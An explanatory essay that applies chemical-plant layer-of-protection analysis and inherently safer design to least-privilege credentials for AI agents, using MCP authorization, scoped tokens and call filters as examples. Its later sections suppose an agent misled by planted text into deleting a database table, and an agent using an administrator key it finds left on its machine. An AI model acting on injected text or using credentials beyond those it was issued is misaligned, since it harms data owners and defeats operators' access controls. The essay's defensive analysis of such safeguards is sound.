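# Least-privilege credentials for AI agents: inherently safer design or protection layer?

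## How process safety counts safeguards, and what an agent's credentials permit

Process safety is the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. Its practitioners estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying the yearly frequency of the event that starts it by the chance that each safeguard fails. AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools so that they can act as well as write, now do work in which one wrong action can also cause a serious loss. Operators often try to limit that loss by restricting the agent's credentials, which are secrets or tokens that a service accepts as proof of what their holder may do.

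An AI agent might maintain a company's production database, which holds its live customer and order records. The agent looks for slow queries, reads logs and proposes changes. If it connects with an administrator's credential, it could also delete the whole database, for example because it misread an instruction or followed text that an attacker had planted in a customer record. If the company replaces that credential with a read-only one, the database will reject any delete request from the agent.

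The risk has fallen, but there is more than one place to record the reduction in a risk estimate. One analyst might lower the frequency of the starting event, reasoning that the deletion can no longer begin. Process engineers often do this for inherently safer design, which removes or shrinks a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it. Another analyst might reason that the agent will send delete requests as often as before, and count the database's permission check as a safeguard that blocks them. An analyst who did both would count the same reduction twice. Choosing the right entry requires knowing the requirements for each number in the engineers' calculation and what a credential does when an agent makes a request.

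### The calculation

Engineers call the method layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. Chemical companies developed it in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the first book on it in 2001. CCPS describes LOPA as a simplified quantitative tool that uses conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. The analyst considers whether a number is nearer to 0.1 or to 0.01 and ignores finer differences.

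An analyst first chooses a scenario: one cause leading to one consequence. If a vessel can burst for three unrelated reasons, that makes three scenarios and three calculations. Next comes the initiating event, which CCPS defines as the minimum combination of failures or errors that can set the sequence going, and its frequency per year. The analyst then lists the independent protection layers, the safeguards that could each stop the scenario unaided, and gives each a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when called on. The estimate is the product:

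*frequency of the harm (per year) = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …*

Finally, the analyst compares the result with the frequency the organization has decided to tolerate, and looks for further reductions if the result is higher.

Only one term in the formula is a frequency. The others must be probabilities, because multiplying two frequencies would give a result in events per year squared, which is meaningless here. A safeguard must therefore either change that frequency or enter as a probability that multiplies it.

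In a plant, for example, a control loop (a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve) might keep the pressure in a vessel steady and fail in the dangerous direction 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. The vessel also has a relief valve, which opens mechanically and vents the contents when the pressure passes a set point. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that a CCPS committee used industry data to put the PFD of such a valve at about 0.01, up from 0.001 in the 2001 book. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in a thousand years.

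The acceptable frequency depends on the harm. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events*, recall that LOPA's originators recommended limits of 0.001 a year for an accident that kills one person and 0.0001 a year for one that kills several. The vessel just meets the first limit but exceeds the second by a factor of ten. The plant could meet the second by adding an independent automatic shutdown with a PFD of 0.1 or by using a control loop that fails a tenth as often. Both options reduce the frequency to 0.0001 a year, but engineers have to show different things before they can claim each improvement.

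### What a safeguard must show to earn credit

Plants have many safeguards, and most never get a number in the formula. CCPS reserves the term independent protection layer for a device, system or action that can keep a scenario from reaching its harmful end regardless of the initiating event and of any other layer. With its account of the guidelines on initiating events and protection layers that it published in 2015, CCPS lists seven core attributes. Bridges and colleagues define each of them, and the relief valve makes most of them concrete:

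- **Independence.** Neither the initiating event nor another layer affects how well this layer performs. A spring-loaded valve needs no signal from the failed control loop. An alarm that reads the loop's own broken sensor would not qualify.
- **Functionality.** The layer can respond successfully to the specific abnormal condition. A valve sized for a slow rise in pressure may be far too small for a runaway reaction.
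- **Integrity.** This is the amount of risk reduction that one can reasonably expect, given how people designed the layer and how they manage it.
- **Reliability.** There is assurance that the layer will work as intended, under stated conditions, for a stated period.
- **Auditability.** Inspections, tests and records let an outsider confirm that the layer still deserves its number. Bridges and colleagues call this attribute "validated, maintained, and audited".
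- **Access security.** Physical and administrative controls make it hard for anyone to alter the layer by accident or without authority.
- **Management of change.** Someone reviews, documents and approves each modification beforehand, unless it is a like-for-like replacement.

Multiplying two safeguards' failure probabilities gives the chance of losing both only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Suppose that two layers each have a PFD of 0.1. Multiplying gives a 0.01 chance of losing both. But if a shared processor causes half of the first layer's failures, and disables the second layer each time, the true chance is at least 0.05. In *Key Issues*, Bridges and colleagues describe companies that model one safety system as two, each with its own sensor and valve, although both depend on the same logic unit.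 This lowers the calculated risk without changing the plant. They write that LOPA cannot be used when safeguards are not independent, and that the analyst then needs a method that represents the shared parts, such as a fault tree.

Analysts find it hard to learn another rule in the same paper, that a PFD covers everything that could disable the layer, including parts that do not appear on its drawing. Relief valves often have an isolation valve upstream or downstream, and a worker who closes it for maintenance may forget to reopen it. Several companies checked their own sites and found that the relief valves had PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02, while the probability of a closed isolation valve was 0.01 to 0.04, even with a tag in place certifying that it was open. The CCPS committee therefore set the PFD of a relief valve with ordinary isolation valves at 0.1, until the site proves by independent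 audit that it leaves them closed less than 0.5% of the time or installs something more reliable than a tag. In the example above, accounting for a forgotten isolation valve raises the estimate from 0.001 to 0.01 a year.

The seven attributes apply to protection layers, but Bridges and colleagues ask for the same discipline when a site claims a lower starting frequency. A site that uses a failure rate lower than the published one has to defend it statistically and in writing, and has to keep up the inspections and calibration that hold the rate down. They complain that many sites look after their protection layers carefully but neglect the equipment whose failure starts the scenario.

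The formula can also include the probability of an enabling condition, which is a state or operation that does not cause the scenario but must be present for it to end in a loss. An enabling condition is neither a failure nor a protection layer.

The paper gives the example of a water pipe in Houston whose electric heating loses power once a year. The pipe freezes only in freezing weather, which the paper estimates at one week in fifty-two, so the estimate is 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 frozen pipes a year. But if the cold snap also causes the power failure, the two happen together and the factor of 0.02 should not be applied. Bridges and colleagues advise analysts to leave enabling conditions out of LOPA almost entirely, because such errors are common and hardly anyone tests these conditions or notices when they change.

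### How far to trust the numbers

Every input to LOPA is uncertain by about a factor of ten either way, so a PFD of 0.01 means somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1. The product of the inputs is at least as uncertain as the least certain input, and the errors can't be counted on to cancel. Bridges and colleagues point out that the same managers and maintenance crews look after the initiating equipment and all the layers, so a badly run site is likely to be worse than its estimate on every input at once.

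Bridges and colleagues cite nuclear power as a warning. An applicant for a reactor licence in the United States had to show that a core meltdown would occur no more than once in a million years per reactor. Over roughly 9,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, they count five published meltdowns and three more that they say never reached the open press. The unpublished three are hard to check, but the five published meltdowns alone give a rate more than 500 times the predicted one. They conclude that a LOPA result below 0.0001 a year is unsupported, and that the method is better at comparing two ways of reducing a risk than at estimating how large the risk is.

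A different correction applies when demands on a safeguard are very frequent. Suppose a layer has a PFD of 0.01, the site tests it once a year, and the initiating event occurs ten times a year. The formula gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents a year, which is too high. With yearly tests, a PFD of 0.01 means that the layer breaks about 0.02 times a year and stays broken until the next test, on average half a year later. The formula counts each of the five demands in that half-year as a separate accident, although the first would already have done the damage and exposed the fault. For layers under such high demand (more than two demands per test interval), Bridges and colleagues tell analysts to replace the initiating event frequency with the layer's own failure rate, here 0.02 a year. This case arises occasionally in process plants and could be routine for software that sends requests all day,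 though Bridges and colleagues write only about plants.

### Roles, tokens and grants

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a research review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do what it asks. People often confuse the two. A request from the maintenance agent can be authentic and still be one the database should refuse.

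A database role is a named set of permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read as opposed to permission to write. An administrator creates a role, attaches permissions to it and assigns accounts to it. A program that logs in under one of those accounts can do what the role allows. The read-only credential in the opening case could be a login whose role permits reading the tables but not changing or deleting them. The database would check a delete statement against that role and return an error.

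A token is a string of characters that a program attaches to its requests in place of a username and password. It represents an authorization that someone has already given, and its scope is the set of actions and resources it covers. Saltzer and Schroeder described a close predecessor, the "capability", an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to the object named on it. Like a ticket, an ordinary access token can be used by whoever holds it. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) security guidance, an attacker who steals one can send requests that look legitimate to the service.

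Many such tokens come from an OAuth grant, which is an act of permission. OAuth is a family of internet standards. Its purpose, according to Hardt (2012) in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, is to let an application obtain limited access to a web service, either on a person's behalf or on its own. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the IETF, which maintains the standards, gives the example of a printing company that needs a customer's photos. Without OAuth, the customer might give the company the password to the whole photo account. With OAuth, the customer logs in to a separate authorization server, which the photo site trusts, and approves the request there. That server then issues the printing company its own token, so the company never receives the password.

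The rule for how much to permit is older than any of these mechanisms. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed least privilege among eight design principles for protection, writing that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Least privilege limits the damage that an accident or error can do, which a process engineer would classify under consequence. It also reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, making unintended or improper uses of a privilege less likely, which the engineer would classify under frequency. They also wrote that the principle shows designers where to install "firewalls", a term for barriers. The text therefore supports more than one placement for a restricted credential in a risk estimate. Saltzer and Schroeder were not estimating accident rates, so they had no reason to choose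 one.

Their list also includes complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object for authority. A narrow credential depends on these checks, because if a service checked the token only when the agent connected and then allowed every request, the token's limits would have no effect.

### How agents get credentials today

Much of current practice uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) describes as an emerging standard, released in late 2024, for communication between AI agents and the services they use. An MCP server offers a service's functions for agents to call, and an MCP client is the software on the agent's side that sends the calls. The language model produces a structured request, such as a function name with its arguments, and the surrounding program carries it out. In many systems that program also holds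 the credential. Surapani and colleagues note that a single action may involve four different parties: the one that chooses the action, the person who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request.

For services reached over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the revision of July 2026, lays out how the client obtains a token:

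1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the status code 401 and points to a description of how to get authorization. It should also name the scope that the request needs, for example "files:read".
2. The client reads that description, finds the authorization server that issues tokens for this service, and identifies itself there.
3. The client opens a browser page on the authorization server. Its request names the service it will call and the scopes it is asking for, and the user approves.
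4. The authorization server returns a code through the browser. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and supplies a secret value to prove that it began the exchange.
5. The client attaches the token to every request from then on. The server has to confirm each time that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this service and no other.

If the token is invalid or has expired, the server answers with 401 again. If the token is valid but does not cover the operation, the server should answer with 403, the error "insufficient_scope" and the required scope. This is complete mediation, because the server checks every request against the token's scope. It refuses every write request from an agent whose token permits only reading files.

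However, the refusal may not be final. The specification recommends that a client acting for a user respond to "insufficient_scope" by requesting a new token that combines its old scopes with the missing one, then retry the request a limited number of times. This "step-up" lets an agent start with few permissions and ask for more when a task requires them, but it also means that the limit on a read-only agent may last only until a busy person clicks "approve". Although the CCPS attributes weren't written for tokens, two of them, access security and management of change, address the same weakness in a relief valve by covering who can alter the safeguard and who has to review the alteration first.

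The protocol cites least privilege and advises clients to request only the scopes that their intended operations need. The Model Context Protocol (2025) revision already instructed servers to announce the required scopes so that clients would not request excessive permissions. How narrow the resulting permissions are depends a good deal on the server's operator. When the server names no scope in its first refusal, the client falls back on requesting every scope that the server lists as supported. That list is meant to hold only the minimum for basic use, but if the operator lists every scope, the client will receive a token that covers all of them.

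Authorization is optional in MCP, so all of this applies only where developers adopt it. The specification also exempts a common type of server from the procedure: one that exchanges text directly with the client through standard input and output, typically on the same machine. Such a server should take its credentials "from the environment", which in practice means from settings and files that someone put there in advance. The user is not shown a browser page or asked to approve a scope. The server uses whatever credential it finds, so if a developer set up the machine with an administrator's password, the agent's requests will carry that password.

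The environment may also hold more than one credential. The machine on which the maintenance agent runs with its read-only login may well have an old administrator's key in a configuration file, and an agent that can read files and run commands can use that key as easily as its own login. What the agent can do therefore depends on its *reachable* credentials, both those issued to it and those left where it can find them. By analogy with the LOPA rule about boundaries, a figure for a read-only login would have to include the forgotten key, just as the figure for a relief valve has to include the isolation valve beneath it. This is an inference from plant practice and is not in CCPS guidance or the MCP specification.

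## Inherently safer design and its place in the risk calculation

When process engineers adopt an inherently safer design, they often lower the starting frequency in the risk calculation. An analyst could treat a read-only credential the same way. Some companies instead assign the design a probability of failure on demand (PFD), as they would for a relief valve, and others remove the scenario from the analysis. It is unclear how many companies follow each practice. The reasons for each depend on what the designers have changed.

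### What you don't have can't leak

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, gave the approach its slogan in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", published as an article in 1978. A profile in The Chemical Engineer, *Trevor Kletz*, links the article to the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England. Dennis Hendershot, a process safety specialist with CCPS, summarizes the argument in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). Kletz thought that designers were too quick to accept a hazard and try to control it. He asked whether plants needed such large quantities of flammable or toxic material, whether something less dangerous would do the same job, and whether the process had to run at such high temperatures and pressures. In the past, he wrote, "we have accepted whatever inventory was called for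 by the design".

He proposed that designers should at least try for a small inventory. He did not want to ban large ones, and he expected that alternatives would often be impossible. He first called the approach "intrinsically safer" and later changed "intrinsically" to "inherently", because "intrinsically safe" already described certain types of electrical equipment.

People applied the idea long before it had a name. AIChE gives the example of building a village on high ground near a river instead of managing floods with dikes and walls.

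The definition depends on the meaning of "hazard", which CCPS defines as a physical or chemical characteristic that has the potential to cause harm. Chlorine's toxicity, for example, is a hazard, and a chlorine detector does not reduce it. To reduce the hazard, engineers have to change the material, the quantity or the operating conditions. Hendershot adds in the CEP article that the improvement must be so fundamental to the design that nobody can change or defeat it without changing the process itself. He also warns that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, since a change that reduces one hazard may increase another or introduce a new one.

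CCPS groups the ways of doing this into four strategies. To *minimise* is to keep less of the hazardous material, or to use smaller equipment where conditions are hazardous. The standard example is the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where a pesticide plant released methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical. The plant made the chemical as an intermediate, a substance that one step produces and a later step uses up. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* explains that storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, instead of the hundred tons that the storage tank could release.

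To *substitute* is to replace a hazardous material or method with a less hazardous one. Rayner Brown (2020), in *Inherently Safer Design Protocol for Process Hazard Analysis*, gives the example of using sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach, instead of chlorine gas. To *moderate* is to keep the material but handle it in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions. A plant might store a liquefied gas cold and near atmospheric pressure instead of warm and under high pressure, so that a hole in the tank would release it more slowly.

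To *simplify* is to remove unnecessary complexity, which leaves fewer opportunities for equipment to fail and for people to make mistakes. Design guidance from IChemE, Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, recommends removing surplus "add-on safety features" and considering whether the choice of design pressure could eliminate the need for overpressure protection. A vessel that can withstand any pressure it will encounter doesn't need a relief valve to keep it from bursting.

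### Inherent, passive, active and procedural safety

Engineers also classify safety measures by what has to happen for them to work. For example, a tank of hexane, a flammable solvent, could overflow and catch fire. Replacing the hexane with a nonflammable solvent would be an *inherent* measure because it removes the hazard. A dike, a wall around the tank, is *passive* because it holds the spill without any device having to operate. A sensor that closes the inlet valve when the level gets too high is *active*, and so is a relief valve, because it has to open. An instruction to check the level before every delivery is *procedural* because someone has to follow it.

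In the CEP article, Hendershot calls inherent and passive measures the most robust and reliable, though he expects a complete safety programme to need all four classes. It is hard to imagine gasoline that isn't flammable, for instance, because its flammability is what makes it useful. A refinery can still hold less gasoline at a time, but it will also need sensors, valves and trained operators.

The classes overlap. Hendershot asks whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is inherently safer or merely passive, and answers that "it does not really matter what you call it" if the design is appropriate. That is sensible advice for choosing a reactor, but it is less helpful for filling in a LOPA worksheet, where causes and safeguards go in different columns.

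### Design that lowers the starting frequency

Kletz's slogan is mostly about consequences, since a smaller inventory means a smaller leak. In *Inherently safer design*, Hendershot (2011) argued that risk also depends on how likely an incident is, and that a design can make an incident inherently less likely while leaving its consequences unchanged. In LOPA terms, he wrote, such a design reduces the frequency of the initiating event. It does not add a protection layer or make an existing one more reliable.

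Suppose a toxic liquid flows through a pipeline with a hundred bolted joints, each of which leaks on average once in a thousand years (the numbers here are invented). The pipeline then leaks on average 0.1 times a year. If the designers replace ninety of the joints with continuous pipe that practically never leaks, the frequency falls to 0.01 a year. A leak from one of the remaining joints would be just as large and toxic as before, so the consequence has not changed.

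Giving the missing joints a probability of failure on demand (PFD) would make little sense, because no demand can be placed on a joint that isn't there. If the new pipe sometimes cracks, the analyst should treat cracks as another cause of leaks and add their frequency to the total.

Others besides Hendershot included likelihood. The Chemical Engineer's *Words from the Wise* (2022), which introduces a collection of Kletz's work, describes the inherently safer approach as reducing hazards, people's exposure to them or the chance that they occur. The first LOPA textbook, CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), also recommends using LOPA to compare early designs. Designers can use it to choose one with a lower initiating event frequency, a lower consequence or better protection layers, which the book treats as three separate improvements.

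CCPS's 2015 *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers* has a short section called "Inherently Safer Design and Initiating Event Frequency". The contents list puts it in the chapter on initiating events, starting on page 59, with the next section starting on page 60. That placement fits Hendershot's account, but a heading is weak evidence because it does not establish that every inherently safer design belongs under initiating events.

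### Design as a credited layer

Other parts of the same literature count process design as a protection layer. The 2001 CCPS book lists the layers in a typical chemical process and puts "the process design (including inherently safer concepts)" first, ahead of control systems, dikes and relief valves. Its index also lists process design under independent protection layers. According to an advance description of the 2015 guidelines, which a bookseller still carries, CCPS divides protection layers into categories, one of which is inherent safety that "eliminates a scenario or fundamentally reduces a hazard". This definition is awkward because a scenario that has been eliminated doesn't need a protection layer.

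A draft of IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, sets out the risk calculation in a worksheet. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces the draft's LOPA annex, which contains the worksheet and is dated November 2000, when national committees were still commenting and voting on it. Each row lists a harmful event and its severity, a cause and its yearly frequency, and then the protection layers, starting with "general process design".

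In the worked example, a reactor loses its cooling water 0.1 times a year. The rising pressure could rupture a plastic column connected to the reactor and release flammable vapour. The team enters 0.1 for process design, 0.1 for the control system, 0.1 for an alarm that prompts an operator to act, 0.1 for restricted access to the area and 0.01 for a relief valve. Multiplying all six figures gives a frequency of one in ten million per year. Without the credit for process design, it would be one in a million.

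The process design entry is strange because it is really a probability of ignition. It represents explosion-proof electrical equipment and a procedure that controls how the plant replaces that equipment. The team judged that the procedure made an ignition source ten times less likely. Under Hendershot's classification, the procedure is procedural, and neither it nor the equipment affects whether the column ruptures. The annex handles this consistently by leaving ignition out of the later formula for fatalities, since the process design entry already accounts for it.

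The annex's general explanation has a better example, a vessel or pipe with a jacket, which is a second wall around the first. If the inner wall leaks, the jacket keeps the material from escaping. The jacket doesn't change how often the inner wall leaks, so the starting frequency stays the same. A PFD suits the jacket well because it acts between the leak and the harm, and it might itself be corroded or cracked when the leak comes.

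In the annex, the design column is for process design that makes the harmful event less likely "when an Initiating Cause occurs". Hendershot discusses design changes that make the initiating event itself rarer, so the two accounts are compatible, though neither source draws the comparison. If a design change prevents some causes from occurring, its effect belongs in the initiating event frequency, while the safeguards include features that keep a cause from leading to a loss.

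This does not resolve every case, partly because some organizations treat inherently safer design as separate from layers of protection. In the State of New Jersey's *IST workshop sample worksheets*, used to review inherently safer technology, a team looks first for two grades of inherently safer design, then for layers of protection. The IEC draft has a similar order of preference. In Frederickson's copy, if the calculated frequency is too high, the team should consider inherently safer changes before adding an automatic safety system, then update the worksheet and recalculate. The copy does not specify which column to update.

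### A vessel strong enough for any pressure

A strong vessel is the hardest case to classify, and it shows why companies disagree. Suppose the control loop that regulates a vessel's heating fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. With the heater fully on and every outlet shut, the contents can reach 12 bar, about twelve times atmospheric pressure. A vessel rated for 8 bar would need a relief valve. The designers choose one rated for 15 bar instead.

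One analyst might delete the scenario. A LOPA scenario needs a cause that leads to a consequence, and here the failure of the loop no longer leads to a burst vessel. However often the loop fails, the pressure will stop at 12 bar, even if no valve opens and no operator notices. On this view, a PFD for the vessel would be an invented number, because the burst cannot happen.

Another analyst might keep the scenario and treat the vessel as a layer, because the vessel may become weaker than designed if corrosion thins its wall or a repair leaves a weak weld. The IEC draft takes this approach. It gives a typical PFD of 0.0001 or better for a vessel rated above the greatest pressure it could meet, compared with 0.01 for a relief valve and 0.1 for a control loop. To use that value, the plant's staff must understand how the vessel corrodes, and must inspect and repair it. The estimate is then 0.1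 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 bursts a year.

The condition is the best argument for keeping the scenario. If the plant neglected the vessel until its PFD was 0.01, the estimate would rise to 0.001 a year, and the 15-bar vessel would protect people no better than an ordinary relief valve. An analyst who had deleted the scenario would have no number to revise. The same would be true if chemists later changed the recipe and the new mixture could reach 20 bar. Someone might still catch the problem when reviewing the change, but only if the analyst had recorded why the scenario was deleted.

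Lowering the starting frequency is the least natural way to account for this vessel, because the loop fails 0.1 times a year whatever the vessel is made of. The initiating event is supposed to be what starts the sequence, which here is the loop failure. An analyst could get a lower figure by redefining it as "pressure exceeds the vessel's rating", which happens less often with a stronger vessel, but that pressure is a result of the loop failure. A change to the heating system can lower the starting frequency. If the old design used three control loops, any of which could cause the overpressure, and the new design uses only one, the frequency falls from 0.3 to 0.1 times a year.

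The only source that describes the disagreement outright is *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a secondary explainer on an automation forum. It reports that some companies assume inherently safer equipment makes certain scenarios impossible, while others give the same features a PFD above zero, and it leaves the choice to each organization's method. The IEC draft independently confirms the practice of giving a strong vessel a PFD. The explainer's report that some companies delete scenarios is plausible, because CCPS's publicity refers to eliminating them.

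A factor of ten has the same effect on the product whether it is in the frequency or in a PFD, so the product can't be used to choose between them. The choice does affect the work that follows. A plant that claims a lower frequency has to show that the cause is rarer and keep it so. A plant that credits a layer has to test or inspect it and show that it is independent of the others. Deleting the scenario ends the work in LOPA, so it needs the strongest justification of the three.

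### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a scenario, even correctly, removes only one pairing of cause and consequence. The table of starting frequencies in Frederickson's copy of the annex includes the spontaneous failure of a single tank or process vessel, at less than once in ten thousand years. In that scenario the vessel is the cause of the accident, so its strength can't also be the safeguard. A plant could properly delete a burst caused by a failed control loop and still have to consider one caused by a flaw in the steel.

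LOPA teams need to estimate the consequence with the same care. Bridges and colleagues complain that teams often assume a vessel will burst as soon as the pressure exceeds the relief valve's set pressure. Manufacturers test vessels with water at 130% or 150% of that pressure, depending on the design code. The vessel should not leak during the test, although instruments and mechanical seals might. Large leaks become likely above 200%. Bridges and colleagues do not expect a catastrophic rupture until the pressure reaches 300% or 400% of the maximum the design allows in service.

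With these margins, a vessel can be strong enough to avoid a rupture but still develop a large leak. If a fault could raise the pressure to 250% of the rating, an analyst might have grounds to delete the rupture scenario but would have to keep the large-leak scenario, which may be the one that kills people if the contents are toxic.

Practitioners have also seen analysts delete scenarios that they should have kept. *More LOPA Misapplied* (2012), a conference paper on common errors, lists "using protective systems to justify scenarios as non-credible", meaning that an analyst treats a scenario as too unlikely to consider because a safeguard should stop it. The same writers had warned in 2008 that an overly optimistic calculation can leave a plant underprotected and exposed to an unacceptable risk.

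For example, suppose an analyst reasons that the 8-bar vessel cannot burst because it has a relief valve, and removes the scenario. The control loop and the relief valve can still fail together, so the vessel bursts 0.001 times a year on average, or 0.01 times if workers sometimes leave an isolation valve closed. But the worksheet shows no risk from bursting, and because the analyst hasn't claimed credit for the relief valve, nobody has to prove that it works.

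The 15-bar vessel and the relief valve both prevent a burst, and a hurried analyst could say "the vessel can't burst" of either. For the strong vessel, the claim depends on the pressure being limited and on the condition of the steel. If the protection is a relief valve, the claim depends on the valve opening each time the pressure rises too far, and the PFD is the probability that it fails to open when needed.

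## Which credential limits remove an ability and which refuse a request

Some credential limits, like the strong vessel, leave an agent with no means of deleting the production database. Others, like the relief valve, leave the agent able to request the deletion and rely on software to refuse every time.

Tracing one delete request shows which limits remove an ability and which refuse a request. Suppose text planted in a customer record misleads the maintenance agent, and its language model produces a structured request to delete the customer table. The program around the model finds the matching tool, attaches a credential and sends the call to the database or web service, which checks it. Seven common designs intervene at different points on this path. Calling these designs inherent, passive, active or procedural is an analogy, because engineers devised those classes for plant equipment.

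### No credential issued

A company might give the agent no login to the production database. The model can still write a delete request, but the program that would send it has no credential to attach. If the program also has no network route to the database, the request never reaches it. Otherwise, the database rejects the connection at login, before it reads the command.

If the agent has no credential for the database, no safeguard has to work when it tries to delete the customer table, so this design is close to inherent safety. It *minimises* the agent's authority to zero. The table is still at risk if the agent finds a credential that someone left within reach, the database accepts connections without a login, or another service deletes the table on the agent's behalf.

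Hendershot's standard is that nobody can defeat the feature without changing the process. A missing login does not meet it, because an administrator can create a login in a minute. Everyone else with a suitable login can also still delete the table just as easily. And an agent that cannot open the database cannot look for slow queries in it, so withholding the login suits only agents that do not need the database.

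### A token or role without the delete permission

If an OAuth token omits the delete scope, a request to delete a table still reaches the web service, which checks the token and returns an error. The deletion goes through if the service's developers forgot the check on that operation, if a scope with a harmless name such as "records:edit" also covers deletion, or if a user approves a wider token when the program asks for one.

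A read-only database role works in much the same way, since the database itself refuses the delete statement. A web service may need a separate check for each operation, but a database normally puts every statement through the same permission system, so developers have fewer chances to forget a check. The remaining weak points are mostly in the setup. The role may inherit permissions from another role, or the agent may be able to call a stored procedure that runs with its owner's permissions.

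Both designs work independently of the model's judgement. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, a study of how to restrict agents' tools, Uppala (2026) cites databases as the example to follow because they enforce permissions themselves and do not rely on instructions to the program that queries them. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) classes least-privilege defaults, sandboxes and network isolation as "structural" mechanisms because they hold whatever the model does. It classes permission gates separately, as "preventive", although a read-only role takes effect through such a gate.

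In the plant engineers' classification, both designs are closest to *active* safety, because the service or database has to run a comparison and act on the result. A dike around a tank is *passive* because it holds liquid simply by being there. A permission check is arguably similar, since it sits in the only path to the data, but it stops a request only if the software runs it.

Both designs also *minimise*, because they give the agent fewer permissions. The *minimise* strategy describes what the administrator granted in advance, while the safety class describes what happens when a request arrives. A read-only role will therefore look like inherently safer design to someone thinking mainly about the grant, and like a safeguard to someone thinking about the request.

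### Access only to a separate copy

The company might instead copy the customer table to another database and give the agent a login that works only there. If that login permits deletion, a delete request destroys only the copy. The production table is untouched, although no component refused the request.

Giving the agent a copy of the production database *substitutes* a less valuable target for the original. For the risk of losing production data, this design is closest to inherent safety, though the separation between the two databases resembles a passive barrier. Production data can be lost only if the agent's actions can still reach it, through a synchronization job that writes changes back, storage that both databases share, or a production login that the agent can find.

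The copy may increase the risk of a leak, because sensitive records now sit in two places. Removing names and addresses before copying would *moderate* that hazard. An agent can test a proposed index on the copy, but correcting a customer's address there would not change the live system.

### A credential issued for one task

The designs so far fix the agent's permissions in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why that is difficult. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's needs are known only once someone gives it a task. In the paper's example, a user asks a browser agent to comment that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and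 write in its comment box, but should have no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write in the comment box.

A short-lived credential can be limited to one task. Suppose the maintenance agent has to delete a temporary table, and an issuing service gives it a credential for that table that expires after ten minutes. A request to delete the customer table fails the scope check, and any request sent after the ten minutes fails the expiry check. But if the issuer can't limit the credential to a single table and grants deletion across the database, a request to delete the customer table within the ten minutes will succeed even though both checks work correctly.

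The issuer therefore makes part of the decision before the request exists, and the service makes the rest. The checks are active, and the issuing step is procedural if a person chooses the scope. If software infers the scope from the task description, its errors matter as much as a person's. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that tasks are often underspecified and that the agent's context may contain untrusted text.

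The design *minimises* the time during which the agent holds the permission. Ten minutes a day is about 0.7% of the day, but the risk would fall to 0.7% of its former level only if harmful requests arrived at random times. An agent is probably most likely to delete the wrong table while it is deleting tables, which is when the credential is valid. The frozen pipe in Houston had the same problem if the cold weather also cut the power.

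Designers can apply the same limit to the agent itself. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose a long-lived agent that keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each task. A "data minimizer" passes the temporary agent only the information the task requires, and the system discards that agent afterwards, along with any planted instructions it picked up. Because the minimizer adjusts its policy by learning from results, they add a separate filter with fixed rules to enforce the basic limits even if the learned policy is wrong.

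A credential's expiry also has to still apply when one agent delegates part of a task to another. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposal for controlling such handovers, lists reuse of stale authority among the failures it is meant to catch.

### A broad token behind a filter

In some systems the program holds a token that permits almost everything, and a filter checks each call against its rules before the program uses the token. If the model generates a call to delete the customer table, the filter either allows the call or blocks it before it reaches the service.

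A useful filter checks the values in a call as well as the tool's name. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes "capability gating", which decides which tools an agent has, from "per-call authorization", which decides whether it may make a particular call with particular values. If an agent is allowed to use a delete tool on test tables, the filter will also let it delete the customer table unless it checks the table's name. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three had capability gating by default, but none had a mandatory check on the values.

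His own filter, ScopeGate, refuses calls to any tool that its policy does not list, then refuses any argument outside an approved set. For payments, it also requires an amount within a ceiling. Calls to some tools must include a key that prevents accidental repeats. If an error occurs at any stage, ScopeGate refuses the call. The policy has to come from the operator and stay out of the model's reach, because otherwise an attacker could plant text that leads the model to change the policy and allow the attacker's request.

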